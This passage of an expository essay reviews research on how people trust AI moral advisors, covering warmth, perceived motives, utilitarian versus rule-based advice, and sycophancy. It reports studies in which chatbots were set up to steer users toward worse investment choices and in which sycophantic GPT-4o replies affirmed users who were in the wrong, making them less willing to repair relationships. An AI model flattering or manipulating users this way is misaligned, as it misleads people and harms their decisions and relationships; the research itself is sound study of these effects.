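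Participants' decisions hardly depended on the assistant's manner. Between 54 and 60 per cent of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to each version of the assistant. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the praise and tailoring may have looked like attempts to persuade. The neutral assistant may also have already been friendly enough, since participants rated its warmth at 4.49 out of 7.

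The budget had a moral side, but the assistant was mainly disputing the experts' estimates of risk. In *Not warm or cold, but appropriate*, an article in *Computers in Human Behavior*, Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao studied a chatbot that answered moral dilemmas. According to Dolan, their experiment had 447 Chinese participants, mostly young, urban and well educated. Each participant first had a twenty-turn conversation with a chatbot about stress and how they coped with it. One version of the chatbot was sympathetic and used emojis, while the other was formal, logical and efficient.

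Participants then read a dilemma involving either harm with no risk of death or a life-and-death situation. The chatbot gave a scripted utilitarian or rule-based answer. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot's competence, benevolence and integrity. They also rated how capable it seemed of deliberate moral choice and of moral emotions such as concern and sympathy.

The chatbot's style had little effect by itself, and the effect it had depended on the dilemma. Warmth did not automatically make the chatbot seem more capable of moral emotion, nor did efficiency make it seem more capable of moral choice. When the stakes were low, participants tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy and more capable of moral emotion. When lives were at stake, they thought the efficient chatbot was more capable of both moral choice and moral emotion, especially if it gave utilitarian advice.

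Participants also attributed slightly more moral emotion to the chatbot when it gave the utilitarian answer than when it refused to cause harm, even though recommending that someone be sacrificed can sound cold. Zhang suggests that they took the answer as a sign of concern for saving as many lives as possible. If that is right, people judged what the chatbot cared about partly from its recommendation, and a serious tone may have made that concern easier to believe.

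Fit may matter because people use tone to judge how well an advisor has understood the situation. A cheerful emoji beside advice about who should die suggests that the advisor hasn't understood it, while a clipped, formal answer to a minor family problem might seem callous. If so, a warm style is evidence of goodwill only when a well-meaning person would use it. Marta's problem is serious but nobody is likely to die, so she might respond well to some sympathy as long as the chatbot also took the debts seriously.

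Zhang and Zhao's efficient chatbot was also more formal and more focused on logic than the warm one, so we can't tell from their experiment whether people would prefer a warm, well-reasoned answer to a cold one when lives are at stake. Dolan gives the direction of the effects but not their size. Zhang also cautions that trust may develop differently when people use a chatbot repeatedly or face real consequences.

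### Having nothing to gain

People may also trust a machine because it seems to want nothing for itself. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* reports four experiments on this idea, besides the one described earlier, which compared checking compliance with making moral decisions. Participants read about a company that wanted to make its products or services ethically but could earn more by relaxing its standards. Either an AI called Evalu8 or a human executive who had completed the same ethics training had to make sure the company kept to its standards.

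The table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale. They measure willingness to buy from the company, except in the bank study, where participants also rated how appropriate the agent's role was.

| Study (participants analysed) | Company or condition | AI checks | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (259) | Athletic shoes | 4.88 | 4.53 |
| 2 (396) | Milk | 5.14 | 4.64 |
| 2 (same participants) | T-shirts | 4.86 | 4.48 |
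| 3 (299) | Bank | 5.24 | 4.21 |
| 4 (601) | Athletic shoes, nothing said about the agent's past | 4.85 | 4.53 |
| 4 (same participants) | Athletic shoes, agent had put profit before ethics | 3.49 | 3.19 |

In the bank study, participants also rated how far the agent had ulterior motives. The AI scored 3.02 and the human 4.36, and this difference statistically explained part of the AI's advantage.

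Study 4 was supposed to provide stronger evidence that people prefer the AI because it seems to lack ulterior motives. If so, the preference should disappear when they learn that both agents have put profit before ethics. But learning this lowered willingness to buy by about 1.35 points for both agents and left the gap between them almost unchanged.

*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* attributes this to a deep-seated belief that humans are more prone to self-interest. Participants still thought the human had stronger ulterior motives than the AI (5.34 versus 4.84), even when both had the same bad record. The test is inconclusive because the experiment never made the two agents' motives look equal. The AI's advantage could also have come from something else, such as a reputation for applying rules consistently.

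The human in these four studies was also easy to distrust, because the executive worked for a company that could profit from lower standards. In at least three of the studies, participants read that executives' pay depended on profits. People might prefer any checker without that incentive, human or machine.

The fifth study removed the word "executive" and gave the human a name. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to say whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical outcomes, with 100 as the strongest preference for the AI. The average rating was higher for compliance than for moral decisions, but both averages were below the midpoint of 50. People leaned slightly towards the human even for checking compliance, though their answers varied widely. Together, the five studies suggest that people prefer an AI checker to a human with an obvious conflict of interest, but not necessarily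 to an ordinary human.

### Why the same lack can help or hurt

Participants in the fifth study also explained their answers. They mentioned AI's lack of ulterior motives about twice as often for compliance as for moral decisions. Another common explanation was that moral situations need a human because they are emotional, subjective or complex. 33 per cent mentioned this for compliance and 52 per cent for moral decisions.

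These explanations make sense if people think about how each job could go wrong. Someone who checks compliance applies a standard that others have set. The main danger is that the checker will ignore it, and self-interest is an obvious reason to do so. Someone who decides what the standard should be could be honest and still fail to understand why forced labour is so terrible for those who endure it. An AI that people think has no feelings seems immune to greed but also incapable of sympathy, so it looks safer for checking compliance but less suitable for setting the standard.

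Marta could be asking either kind of question. She may already believe that a promise is binding unless keeping it would cause serious harm. If she asks whether the risk to her brother-in-law is serious enough, she wants the chatbot to apply her own rule, and she could welcome its detachment. If she asks whether loyalty to her sister matters more than his savings, she may want an advisor who knows what loyalty feels like. In practice the two kinds of question are seldom separate, since even applying her rule requires judging what counts as serious harm.

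People can distrust ulterior motives, meaning selfish or hidden ones, without wanting an AI to have no motives at all. Wanting what is best for someone else is also a motive, and participants in the trust game sent the most money to partners who had it. A chatbot can therefore seem to care about Marta and still benefit from seeming disinterested, provided she doesn't think it wants anything for itself.

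### Good intentions and the freedom to act

*The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (2022) reports a study in which 340 participants read about an autonomous security robot. They trusted the robot more when its stated intent was benevolent than when it was to protect itself. The results also suggested that stated intent matters most when the robot has discretion over how to carry it out.

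Lyons and colleagues give the example of a rescue robot that finds an injured person, says it wants to help and then moves on because it has to follow a fixed route. The victim would probably react badly to the kind words. We rarely face this problem with humans, because we assume that people who say they want to help are free to try.

People may wonder how much freedom a chatbot has over what it says. If Marta thinks the company has scripted its sympathetic phrases, she will treat "I want what's best for you and your family" more as a reflection of the company's style guide than as evidence about the advice. She might give the phrase more weight if the chatbot adjusted its recommendation after she explained that her sister had been ill. This extrapolates from robots that act to a chatbot that only advises, and the two may differ. Lyons and colleagues also warn that people may conclude a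 machine is trying to exploit them if it claims to share their goals but does not work towards those goals.

### The company behind the machine

Even if a chatbot has no interests, the company that runs it does, and people seem able to consider both. Participants in Lalot and Bertram's research attributed integrity and the other traits to the chatbot itself, not just to the company behind it. But *The Social Triad Model* cites research in which people who could also blame others shifted some blame from a robot to its owner, but not from a human worker to the worker's manager. People apparently see less separation between a robot and whoever deploys it than between an employee and an employer.

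The evidence is mixed on whether a commercial interest makes people wary of an AI's advice. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites a study by Farmer and Harding, who found that explicit signs of a profit motive can make people less willing to pay for products recommended by an AI than for those recommended by a human.

An experiment on investment advice found no such penalty. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked participants to choose between two providers of funds that followed the same index. One had lower purchase fees and the other had lower management fees. For any given investment, one provider was cheaper overall, but participants could not easily see which. Some got advice from a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to promote a randomly chosen provider.

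Compared with no advice, a neutrally presented chatbot raised the share of people choosing the better provider by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that provider and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. In another version, the chatbot belonged to the participant's bank, and participants learned that the bank had a financial interest in their choice. Another participant played the bank and received a bonus if the investor followed the chatbot. The disclosure did not reliably change the chatbot's influence. Greubel and colleagues also cite research by Salvi and others in which telling people that products were sponsored did not significantly reduce a chatbot's ability to sell them.

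These results concern what people chose, not how much they trusted the chatbot. Participants may have become more suspicious of the bank and still followed its advice because they could not work out the fees themselves. The chatbot also gave arguments, which may have seemed sound regardless of who was paying. We can conclude that disclosing a commercial motive does not always protect people, but not that people ignore such motives.

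Showing people how a chatbot manipulates them may affect trust more than disclosing who profits. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in an AI's advice. The 238 people who used it rated the advice as more biased and less helpful than a control group of 250 did, and were less inclined to rely on it. Their ratings of whether AI has users' best interests at heart fell from 4.61 to 4.18, while the control group's barely changed, from 4.60 to 4.54.

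Seeing the tactics exposed reliably lowered people's faith in AI's goodwill. Ratings of AI's competence fell in both groups, but not reliably further among those who saw the tactics exposed than in the control group. This is some evidence that people judge goodwill and competence separately, and that one chatbot's behaviour can damage the reputation of others.

All this research on commercial motives is about products, investments or general advice, where a company can profit from a particular answer. With moral advice, the company usually benefits instead when the user likes the answer enough to come back. The maker of Marta's chatbot has nothing to gain from her telling her brother-in-law about the debts or keeping quiet. She could be right that the chatbot has no stake in her family's affairs and still overlook its maker's interest in pleasing her.

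## The moral principle the AI applies

People also judge an advisor's character by what it recommends. If a friend tells Marta to break a promise because that would do the most good overall, Marta might agree but still wonder whether the friend would reveal Marta's secrets for the same reason. A chatbot's advice could raise a similar doubt. Psychologists studied this doubt about human advisors before they studied it about AI.

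### People who would sacrifice one to save five

Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, showed Americans how other people had answered the footbridge dilemma. One person would push a stranger off the bridge because "it is better to save five lives rather than one". Another refused because "killing people is just wrong, even if it has good consequences". Participants thought the person who refused was more moral and more trustworthy.

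In a trust game with real stakes, participants also sent more of their money to a partner who had rejected the sacrifice (59 per cent) than to one who had endorsed it (40 per cent). Most participants would have refused to push as well, so they may partly have favoured people like themselves. But the minority who would have pushed did not prefer partners who agreed with them.

The difference depended on how the one person would die. The table shows what share of their money participants sent, on average, in three studies with the same design.

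| How the one person would die | Sent to a partner who rejected the sacrifice | Sent to a partner who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed off the bridge | 63% | 40% |
| Dropped from the bridge through a trapdoor | 67% | 56% |
| Hit by the trolley after someone diverts it | 53% | 59% (difference not reliable) |

Nobody touches the victim in the trapdoor version, so a dislike of physical violence can't be the whole explanation. In the first two versions, the victim's body stops the trolley, so his death is the means of saving the others. In the third, his death is a side effect, which many people find easier to justify. In a larger experiment of 740 people, 70 per cent preferred a partner who had rejected the sacrifice on the footbridge, but 64 per cent preferred one who had endorsed diverting the trolley.

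The footbridge result seems fairly reliable. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists a successful 2017 replication by Bostyn and Roets under *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023), by the same two researchers and Chandrashekar, qualifies the finding. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett point out that none of this shows that people who reject the sacrifice are actually more trustworthy.

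### Safer partners or more predictable ones

One explanation is that people who follow moral rules look like safer partners. Someone who refuses to use a stranger as a means of saving others probably won't use you either. Another is that rule-followers are easier to predict, since a utilitarian's behaviour depends on a calculation that others can't see and that may change. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman combined the two ideas in Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, a conversation with Molly Crockett. He said people can't fully trust someone who judges by consequences, because that person might decide to break a rule when dealing with them.

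Everett, Pizarro and Crockett favour the first explanation. In one of their experiments, people thought better of someone who endorsed pushing the stranger if that person had found the decision very difficult. The difficulty suggested that the person also felt the pull of the rule against killing. However, the difficulty did not reliably change how much money participants sent.

Another of their experiments tested the two explanations against each other. A soldier is caught in a trap and begs not to be left behind, because the enemy would torture him to death. One potential partner said the soldier's leader should kill him to spare him the suffering, while another said killing is just wrong. The second partner was applying a fixed rule and should have been easier to predict. But participants sent the first one more money (64 per cent against 51), even though they rated the second as more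 moral.

The soldier's wishes were slightly unclear in that version, so in a follow-up with 454 people he explicitly asked either to die or to live. Participants gave more money and higher trust ratings to partners who respected his request. David Pizarro, quoted by Newswise, concluded that we like people who stick to moral rules because those rules emphasise respect for what others want, not because such people are "sticklers for the letter of the law".

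The evidence for predictability is more recent. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (Myers and Everett, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Turpin and colleagues in which utilitarians seemed less predictable and less moral than rule-followers. When the researchers made the utilitarians seem more predictable, the difference disappeared. Also in 2021, Walker and colleagues found that people even prefer predictable wrongdoers to unpredictable ones. In their own later experiments, Myers and Everett also found that people trusted consistent advisors more, though they trusted consistently rule-based ones most.

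Turpin and colleagues' result is strong evidence for the predictability explanation because they changed predictability directly. The soldier's dilemma is weaker evidence against that explanation than it first appears, since someone who always respects other people's wishes is also predictable, especially to those people. The diverted trolley is harder for it to explain. A utilitarian who would divert the trolley is calculating just as much as one who would push someone, yet people did not distrust him. Both explanations are probably partly right.

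They may not apply equally to an AI. Marta's chatbot will probably never be able to sacrifice her for five strangers, so she has less reason to ask whether it would make a safe partner. But she does have reason to care about predictability. If she plans to keep using the chatbot, she may want to know whether it will tell her to break a promise whenever breaking it would do slightly more good than keeping it.

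### The same advice from a human and an AI

Myers and Everett tested whether people judge an AI by its moral principles in the same way they judge a human. In their first study, 1,008 people in the UK read two life-and-death dilemmas and said what they thought should be done. Half the participants then received advice from human advisors and half from AI advisors. Each participant saw one advisor give utilitarian advice on one dilemma and a different advisor give rule-based advice on the other.

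In one of the two dilemmas, the harm was a means of saving the others. It involved either smothering a crying baby so soldiers would not find people hiding in a cellar, or crashing into a motorcyclist to prevent a deadly pile-up. In the other, the harm was a side effect of either redirecting poisonous gas from a hospital room with several patients into a room with one, or taking oxygen from one unconscious person on a damaged submarine to save a larger group.

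Human and AI advisors gave the same justifications. The utilitarian advisor said that "killing the one person would bring about better consequences overall". The rule-based advisor called killing "just wrong" and added that the duty not to kill holds "even if killing has good consequences in a specific case".

The second study, with 1,030 people in the UK, kept the baby and motorcyclist cases but replaced the side-effect cases with dilemmas about helping. Psychologists distinguish two parts of utilitarianism: instrumental harm, which is harming someone for the greater good, and impartial beneficence, which is giving strangers' interests the same weight as those of family and friends. Ordinary people who accept one are only slightly more likely to accept the other.

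In one of the new dilemmas, an engineer has planned to spend a week building houses for charity, but her mother is lonely and housebound after an operation. In the other, a father can use the money he has saved for charity to help protect children in distant countries from malaria or to contribute to a guide dog for a child at his son's school. The utilitarian advisor recommended the houses and the malaria charity, while the rule-based advisor appealed to our special duties to people close to us.

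Participants in both studies trusted the AI advisors less than the human ones. They were also less willing to trust the AI on other issues, and would blame someone more for following its advice. Ratings of the AI still tended to be above the midpoint of the scale, so participants did not distrust it outright.

The effect of the advice itself varied with the dilemma. The last column of the table shows the effect that remained after Myers and Everett controlled for how much each participant agreed with the advice.

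| Dilemma | Participants for and against the utilitarian option | Which advisor people trusted more | After controlling for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm as a side effect (Study 1) | 70% for, 18% against | Utilitarian | Rule-based, slightly |
| Harm as a means (Study 1) | 42% for, 46% against | Rule-based | Rule-based, slightly |
| Harm as a means (Study 2) | 45% for, 47% against | Rule-based | Rule-based, especially if human |
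| Impartial helping (Study 2) | 22% for, 67% against | Rule-based | No reliable difference |

The preference for rule-based advisors therefore reversed when the harm was a side effect, apparently because most participants themselves favored redirecting the gas or oxygen. Myers and Everett describe a similar result from 2019, when Young and Monroe asked people about a self-driving car in a dilemma like the diverted trolley. People trusted decision-makers who made the utilitarian choice more than those who did not, and they trusted humans more than AI. Making the utilitarian choice increased trust in the car about as much as it increased trust in a human.

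Designers of self-driving cars therefore have less reason to worry about utilitarian choices than about the general distrust of machines. Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023) warn in *Humans, machines, and double standards* that the public could react more critically to accidents involving autonomous vehicles than to those involving human drivers.

For impartial helping, the preference for rule-based advice disappeared after controlling for whether people agreed with the advice. People seem to have trusted the utilitarian advisor less because they disagreed with it, not because they took its advice as a sign of bad character. Advice to build houses for strangers may ask too much, but it doesn't show a willingness to hurt anyone.

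Research on humans had suggested that impartial advice might even raise trust in an AI. In *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett et al., 2018), people thought that someone who endorsed impartial helping would make a worse friend but a better political leader. A later study of 23,000 people in 22 countries, which Myers and Everett also describe, found that during the COVID-19 pandemic people had more trust in leaders who wanted to send medicine wherever in the world it would do the most good. An AI advisor is supposed to be impartial too, so people might have judged it as they judge a leader.

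They didn't, but the questions were different. Sending medicine abroad is a public policy question, whereas the engineer has to choose between strangers and her own mother. People may want impartiality from an AI that allocates hospital beds but not from one that advises them about their family.

Marta's problem is more like the engineer's than the one about the crying baby in the cellar. The chatbot advises her to put preventing harm above loyalty to her sister, and nobody's life is at stake. If the same pattern holds, she may trust the chatbot less, but mainly if she disagrees with its advice. The comparison is not exact, because telling the husband would also hurt her sister. But that harm would be a side effect of protecting him, and people seem more willing to accept such harms.

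### What people expect a machine to recommend

The second study also asked participants how surprised they were by the advice. Their answers indicated that they expected AI advisors to be more utilitarian and human advisors to be more rule-based. The less the advice surprised them, the more they trusted the advisor.

The gap in trust between human and AI advisors was widest when the advice was unsurprising, so an AI gained less than a human from giving the advice people expected. Participants rated how surprising the advice was after reading it, so the ratings can't show that surprise itself lowers trust. Someone who disliked the advice might have called it surprising for that reason.

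People trust unsurprising advice and expect an AI to be utilitarian, yet they mostly trust a utilitarian AI less. These findings are compatible because people can expect something of an advisor and still hold it against them. Most people expect a used-car dealer to exaggerate, for example, and trust him less because of it. Myers and Everett suggest that expecting AI to be utilitarian may even be part of why people are averse to machines making moral decisions. If so, giving rule-based advice should make people trust an AI more. Participants still trusted an AI that gave rule-based advice less than a human who gave it, but one such answer may not be enough to change their view of AI in general.

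Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) found a similar expectation in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, which compared moral judgements of humans and robots in two online experiments with 316 people in total. People more strongly expected a robot than a human to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and blamed the robot more than the human if it didn't. They generally thought it was permissible for a human to make the sacrifice, but blamed the human more for making it than for doing nothing.

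These experiments measured blame, not trust, and the robot acted rather than gave advice. Someone might blame a robot for letting four people die and still feel safer around it than around one that would kill someone to save them. The experiments do support the idea that people hold humans and machines to different standards in such dilemmas.

That difference does not appear everywhere. *AI in the Sky* compared a human drone pilot with two artificial agents, each of which had to decide whether to launch a missile. More than 80 per cent of participants said the agent should launch it, whether the agent was human or artificial. They assigned blame differently, apparently because they could more easily see the human pilot as part of a social structure that might justify the decision. For example, a pilot can say his commanders approved the strike, but people may not think of a machine as having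 commanders in that sense.

People may also expect machines to take action rather than to save the most lives. In the usual trolley problem, the utilitarian option is to act and the rule-based option is to do nothing, so we can't tell which of the two people expect. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with a total of 3,752 participants, in which doing nothing was not an option. A robot or a human had to rescue either one innocent victim of an accident or the two people who had caused it. Participants judged the robot more favourably when it rescued the innocent person, even though this saved fewer lives.

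Guilt complicates that comparison, because a utilitarian who cares about deterring accidents might also favour the innocent victim. Still, the comparison suggests that people don't simply want robots to count lives. The dilemmas about impartial helping avoid the problem in another way, since building houses and staying with one's mother are both actions. Myers and Everett found signs that the difference in expectations was smaller in these dilemmas than in the harm dilemmas, but the result fell just short of statistical significance.

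Today's chatbots may not be especially utilitarian. The language models in the research reported by PsyPost tended to choose inaction, which in a typical sacrificial dilemma means refusing to harm the one person. Myers and Everett designed their advisors not to resemble existing chatbots, so participants may have drawn on a general image of AI as cold and calculating. Someone who has often asked a chatbot for advice might have quite different expectations.

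### Why endorsing harm may cost a human more

In the two UK studies, participants' unadjusted ratings showed no reliable difference in how utilitarian advice affected trust in AI and human advisors. When Myers and Everett controlled for agreement in the second study, endorsing harm as a means reduced trust in the human advisor more than in the AI. The headline of the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* adds "especially when it's utilitarian", which could suggest, contrary to these results, that utilitarian advice damages trust in an AI more than trust in a human.

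This doesn't mean that people preferred a utilitarian AI to a utilitarian human. Suppose, with invented numbers, that among people who agree equally with the advice, endorsing the harm lowers trust in a human from 5.0 to 4.2 and in an AI from 4.4 to 4.0. They still trust the AI less, even though trust in the human fell twice as much.

The result needs replication. The first study used the same cases of the baby and the motorcyclist, and found a smaller difference in the same direction that could easily be due to chance. The later study in 12 countries seems to point the other way, because the gap it found between human and AI advisors was larger for utilitarian advice.

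If the effect is real, expectations could explain it. People may sharply revise their opinion of a human who recommends smothering a baby, because that advice is unusual from a human, whereas an AI that gives it only confirms what they already thought. The idea of safer partners leads to a similar prediction. People might one day depend on a human advisor as a friend or neighbour, so his willingness to sacrifice someone could matter to them in a way that an AI's does not.

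A third possibility is that people infer less about a machine's intentions from its advice. *How Humans Judge Machines*, which draws on dozens of experiments in the United States, concludes that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. They may therefore take a human's advice as a sign of callousness and an AI's as the output of a calculation. This is hard to reconcile with Samson and Zaleskiewicz's trust game, in which a partner's intentions mattered more when the partner was an AI. But participants in that game were told the AI's intentions explicitly. People may care a great deal about a machine's intentions when they are told what they are, but not try to infer them from its moral advice.

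Myers and Everett suggest that AI advisors might be useful for raising utilitarian options that people may hesitate to mention for fear of seeming heartless. Some of these options deserve consideration even if they turn out to be wrong. A cousin who urged Marta to reveal her sister's debts might look disloyal to the whole family. A chatbot could raise the option with less damage to its reputation, and Marta could then decide whether the promise mattered more.

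## Agreement with the user and flattery

People trust an advisor more when it recommends what they already think is right. In Myers and Everett's first two studies, this agreement mattered more than whether the advice was utilitarian or rule-based, or whether it came from a human or an AI. Some of that trust may be sensible, since people need some way to recognise good judgement. But developers can build chatbots that agree with everyone, and people seem to trust them too.

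### How much agreement counts

Participants gave their own answers before seeing any advice, so Myers and Everett could score each person's agreement with the advisor from −3 (completely opposed) to 3 (in complete agreement). The table shows how strongly trust depended on agreement, on the advisor and on the advice, each with the others held constant. The agreement column gives the rise in trust, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation increase in agreement. The other columns give the difference in trust, also in standard deviations, between two kinds of advisor or advice.

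| Dilemma | Agreement | Human rather than AI | Rule-based rather than utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm as a side effect (Study 1) | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Harm as a means (Study 1) | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Harm as a means (Study 2) | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Impartial helping (Study 2) | 0.49 | 0.29 | −0.03 (not reliable) |

Agreement clearly had the largest effect, though the exact ratios don't mean much, because a standard deviation of agreement and a switch from one type of advice to another are different sorts of change. Agreement mattered about as much for AI advisors as for human ones, and people who agreed equally with both still trusted the AI less.

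Controlling for agreement means comparing people who agreed equally with the advice they received. In the harm dilemmas, a preference for rule-based advisors remained after this control, which suggests that advice also affects trust in some way other than through agreement. But the remaining preference is small and could partly reflect imperfect measurement, because a single question about what someone should do can't show whether a participant shared the advisor's reasons.

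The link between agreement and trust is better evidence than an ordinary correlation because Myers and Everett assigned the advice at random. Whether an advisor agreed with a particular participant was largely a matter of luck, so it is unlikely that trusting people simply happened to agree more. But the advisors gave everyone the same scripted answers and knew nothing about participants' opinions, so nobody had reason to feel flattered. Participants may have enjoyed hearing their own view, or they may have been confident in it and taken the advisor's agreement as a sign of good judgement.

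Agreement also seems to matter less when people know more about an advisor. In two later studies, participants saw how several advisors answered three versions of the same dilemma. Agreement accounted for only 1 or 2 per cent of the variation in trust, while the pattern of an advisor's answers accounted for 29 per cent in one study and 42 per cent in the other. These participants gave their own opinions after seeing the advisors' answers, so this measure of agreement is less reliable than the earlier one.

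### Chatbots that take the user's side

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to affirm the user whether or not the user is right. The main evidence on how it affects moral advice comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), which reports three experiments on personal conflicts, involving 2,405 participants in the United States.

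In two of the experiments, participants imagined that they had written one of four posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all four writers were in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with them. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, the affirming reply was GPT-4o's own. For the disapproving reply, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite its answer to reach the opposite verdict, using the arguments from the forum's human reply but keeping its own style. One experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants thought a human or an AI had written it.

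In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat. The researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and another to treat them as the opposite. The affirming version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots did.

The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after affirming replies than after disapproving ones. Participants rated trust from 0 to 7, using Malle and Ullman's questionnaire, and everything else from 1 to 7. Willingness to repair the relationship covered apologising, doing something to improve the situation and changing one's behaviour.

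| Outcome | Imagined conflict, style varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801) | Real conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People who discussed a real conflict with the affirming chatbot reported 9 per cent more moral trust and 8 per cent more performance trust than those who talked to the disapproving one. They also felt 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. The chatbot's replies thus changed people's view of themselves more than their view of the chatbot. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those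 who had received affirming ones.

The affirming chatbot gained about as much performance trust, on words such as "capable" and "meticulous", as moral trust, which includes goodwill. If people had only felt that it was kind to them, it should have gained mostly moral trust. They seem to have thought that a chatbot that took their side was also better at its job.

Affirming participants raised their moral trust by 0.68 points, which was not enough to offset the 1.09-point drop when they believed an AI rather than a human had written the reply.

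A friendly manner may have cancelled part of the benefit. In the experiment that varied style, the gain in moral trust was 0.57 points smaller when the reply was warm, which would remove almost all of the 0.61-point gain in the table. That estimate is very uncertain, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 1.14. But *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments with similar results, in which sycophancy combined with a very friendly manner reduced trust because users found so much agreement inauthentic or manipulative. Users may be more likely to take "you did nothing wrong" as a real judgement when the tone is neutral, because a very affectionate advisor may sound as if it would say that to anybody.

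### Approval or the absence of criticism

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, so we can't tell from their results whether approval raised trust or disapproval lowered it. They had considered including a neutral reply, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used different instructions to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and one was an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions, included for comparison. In one study, 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of these versions, and in another, 198 people got feedback on their emails.

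Users trusted the accuracy-first version less than the ordinary one and found it less respectful. However, neither sycophantic version earned reliably more trust than the ordinary one. This suggests that disagreement lowers trust in an AI, while extra flattery does little to raise it. With only about 50 people per version, each study could have missed a modest gain. The ordinary version was also far from neutral. On one standard test it agreed with users' stated views 71.7 per cent of the time, compared with 54.8 per cent for the accuracy-first version and 89.5 per cent for the most sycophantic one.

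Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared sycophantic AI with a more neutral AI in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They used a second round of editing to remove validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. In one of their experiments, 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without being told which was which. Afterwards, 54.6 per cent said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one.

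People who chose the flattering chatbot tended to say that it understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, and those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to praise its objectivity. Because people can prefer a flattering chatbot without thinking that it gives better advice, the preference is weaker evidence that they trust its judgement, although it may still affect where they go for advice. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, those who used the sycophantic chatbot became almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among people who used the neutral chatbot.

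The neutral comparison also qualifies Cheng and colleagues' finding that people felt more in the right. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, but some of the difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments may have arisen because criticism made people reconsider, while approval left their views largely unchanged.

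### Mistaking agreement for objectivity

People are poor at noticing bias in their own favour. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues had 3,285 people talk to chatbots about gun control, abortion, immigration or healthcare. Participants consistently preferred the chatbots that validated their views. They saw these chatbots as unbiased, and the ones that challenged their views as highly biased.

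After talking to one of the validating chatbots, participants were also more likely to rate themselves above average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. This effect may not last, or it may depend on the topic, since Ibrahim and colleagues found no reliable effect of this kind after three weeks of conversations about personal matters.

Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, reports that Rathje and colleagues' last experiment tested two parts of sycophancy separately. Some chatbots offered facts that supported or opposed the user's view, while others validated or disagreed without offering facts. Attitudes became more extreme mainly because of one-sided facts, while people enjoyed the conversations mainly because of validation. The changes in attitude were small. According to Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About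 'AI Sycophancy'*, extremity rose by 2.68 percentage points in the first experiment and certainty by 4.04.

These were political topics, but the distinction also applies to moral advice. A chatbot could tell Marta that she is a loyal sister, or it could list only the reasons for keeping her promise. She might recognise the compliment as flattery but not notice that the list was one-sided. Cheng and colleagues report in their preprint that, in the conversations about personal conflicts, people called the affirming chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest" about as often as they did the disapproving one.

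Warning people that a chatbot may be sycophantic slightly reduces their trust in it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the chat saying that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations and performance trust by 0.11. The confidence intervals in Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment suggest that affirmation raised moral trust by roughly 0.27 standard deviations and performance trust by roughly 0.31. The warning may therefore have removed more than half of the gain in moral trust and about a third of the gain in performance trust. People who saw the warning felt as understood and cared for as those who didn't.

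### Opinions and interests

A verdict that agrees with a person's opinion is usually convenient for them too. If a chatbot tells Marta that she has no duty to speak up, it may confirm what she believes, and it also spares her an awful conversation. People who trust the chatbot more after such a verdict could be responding to the agreement or to the convenience.

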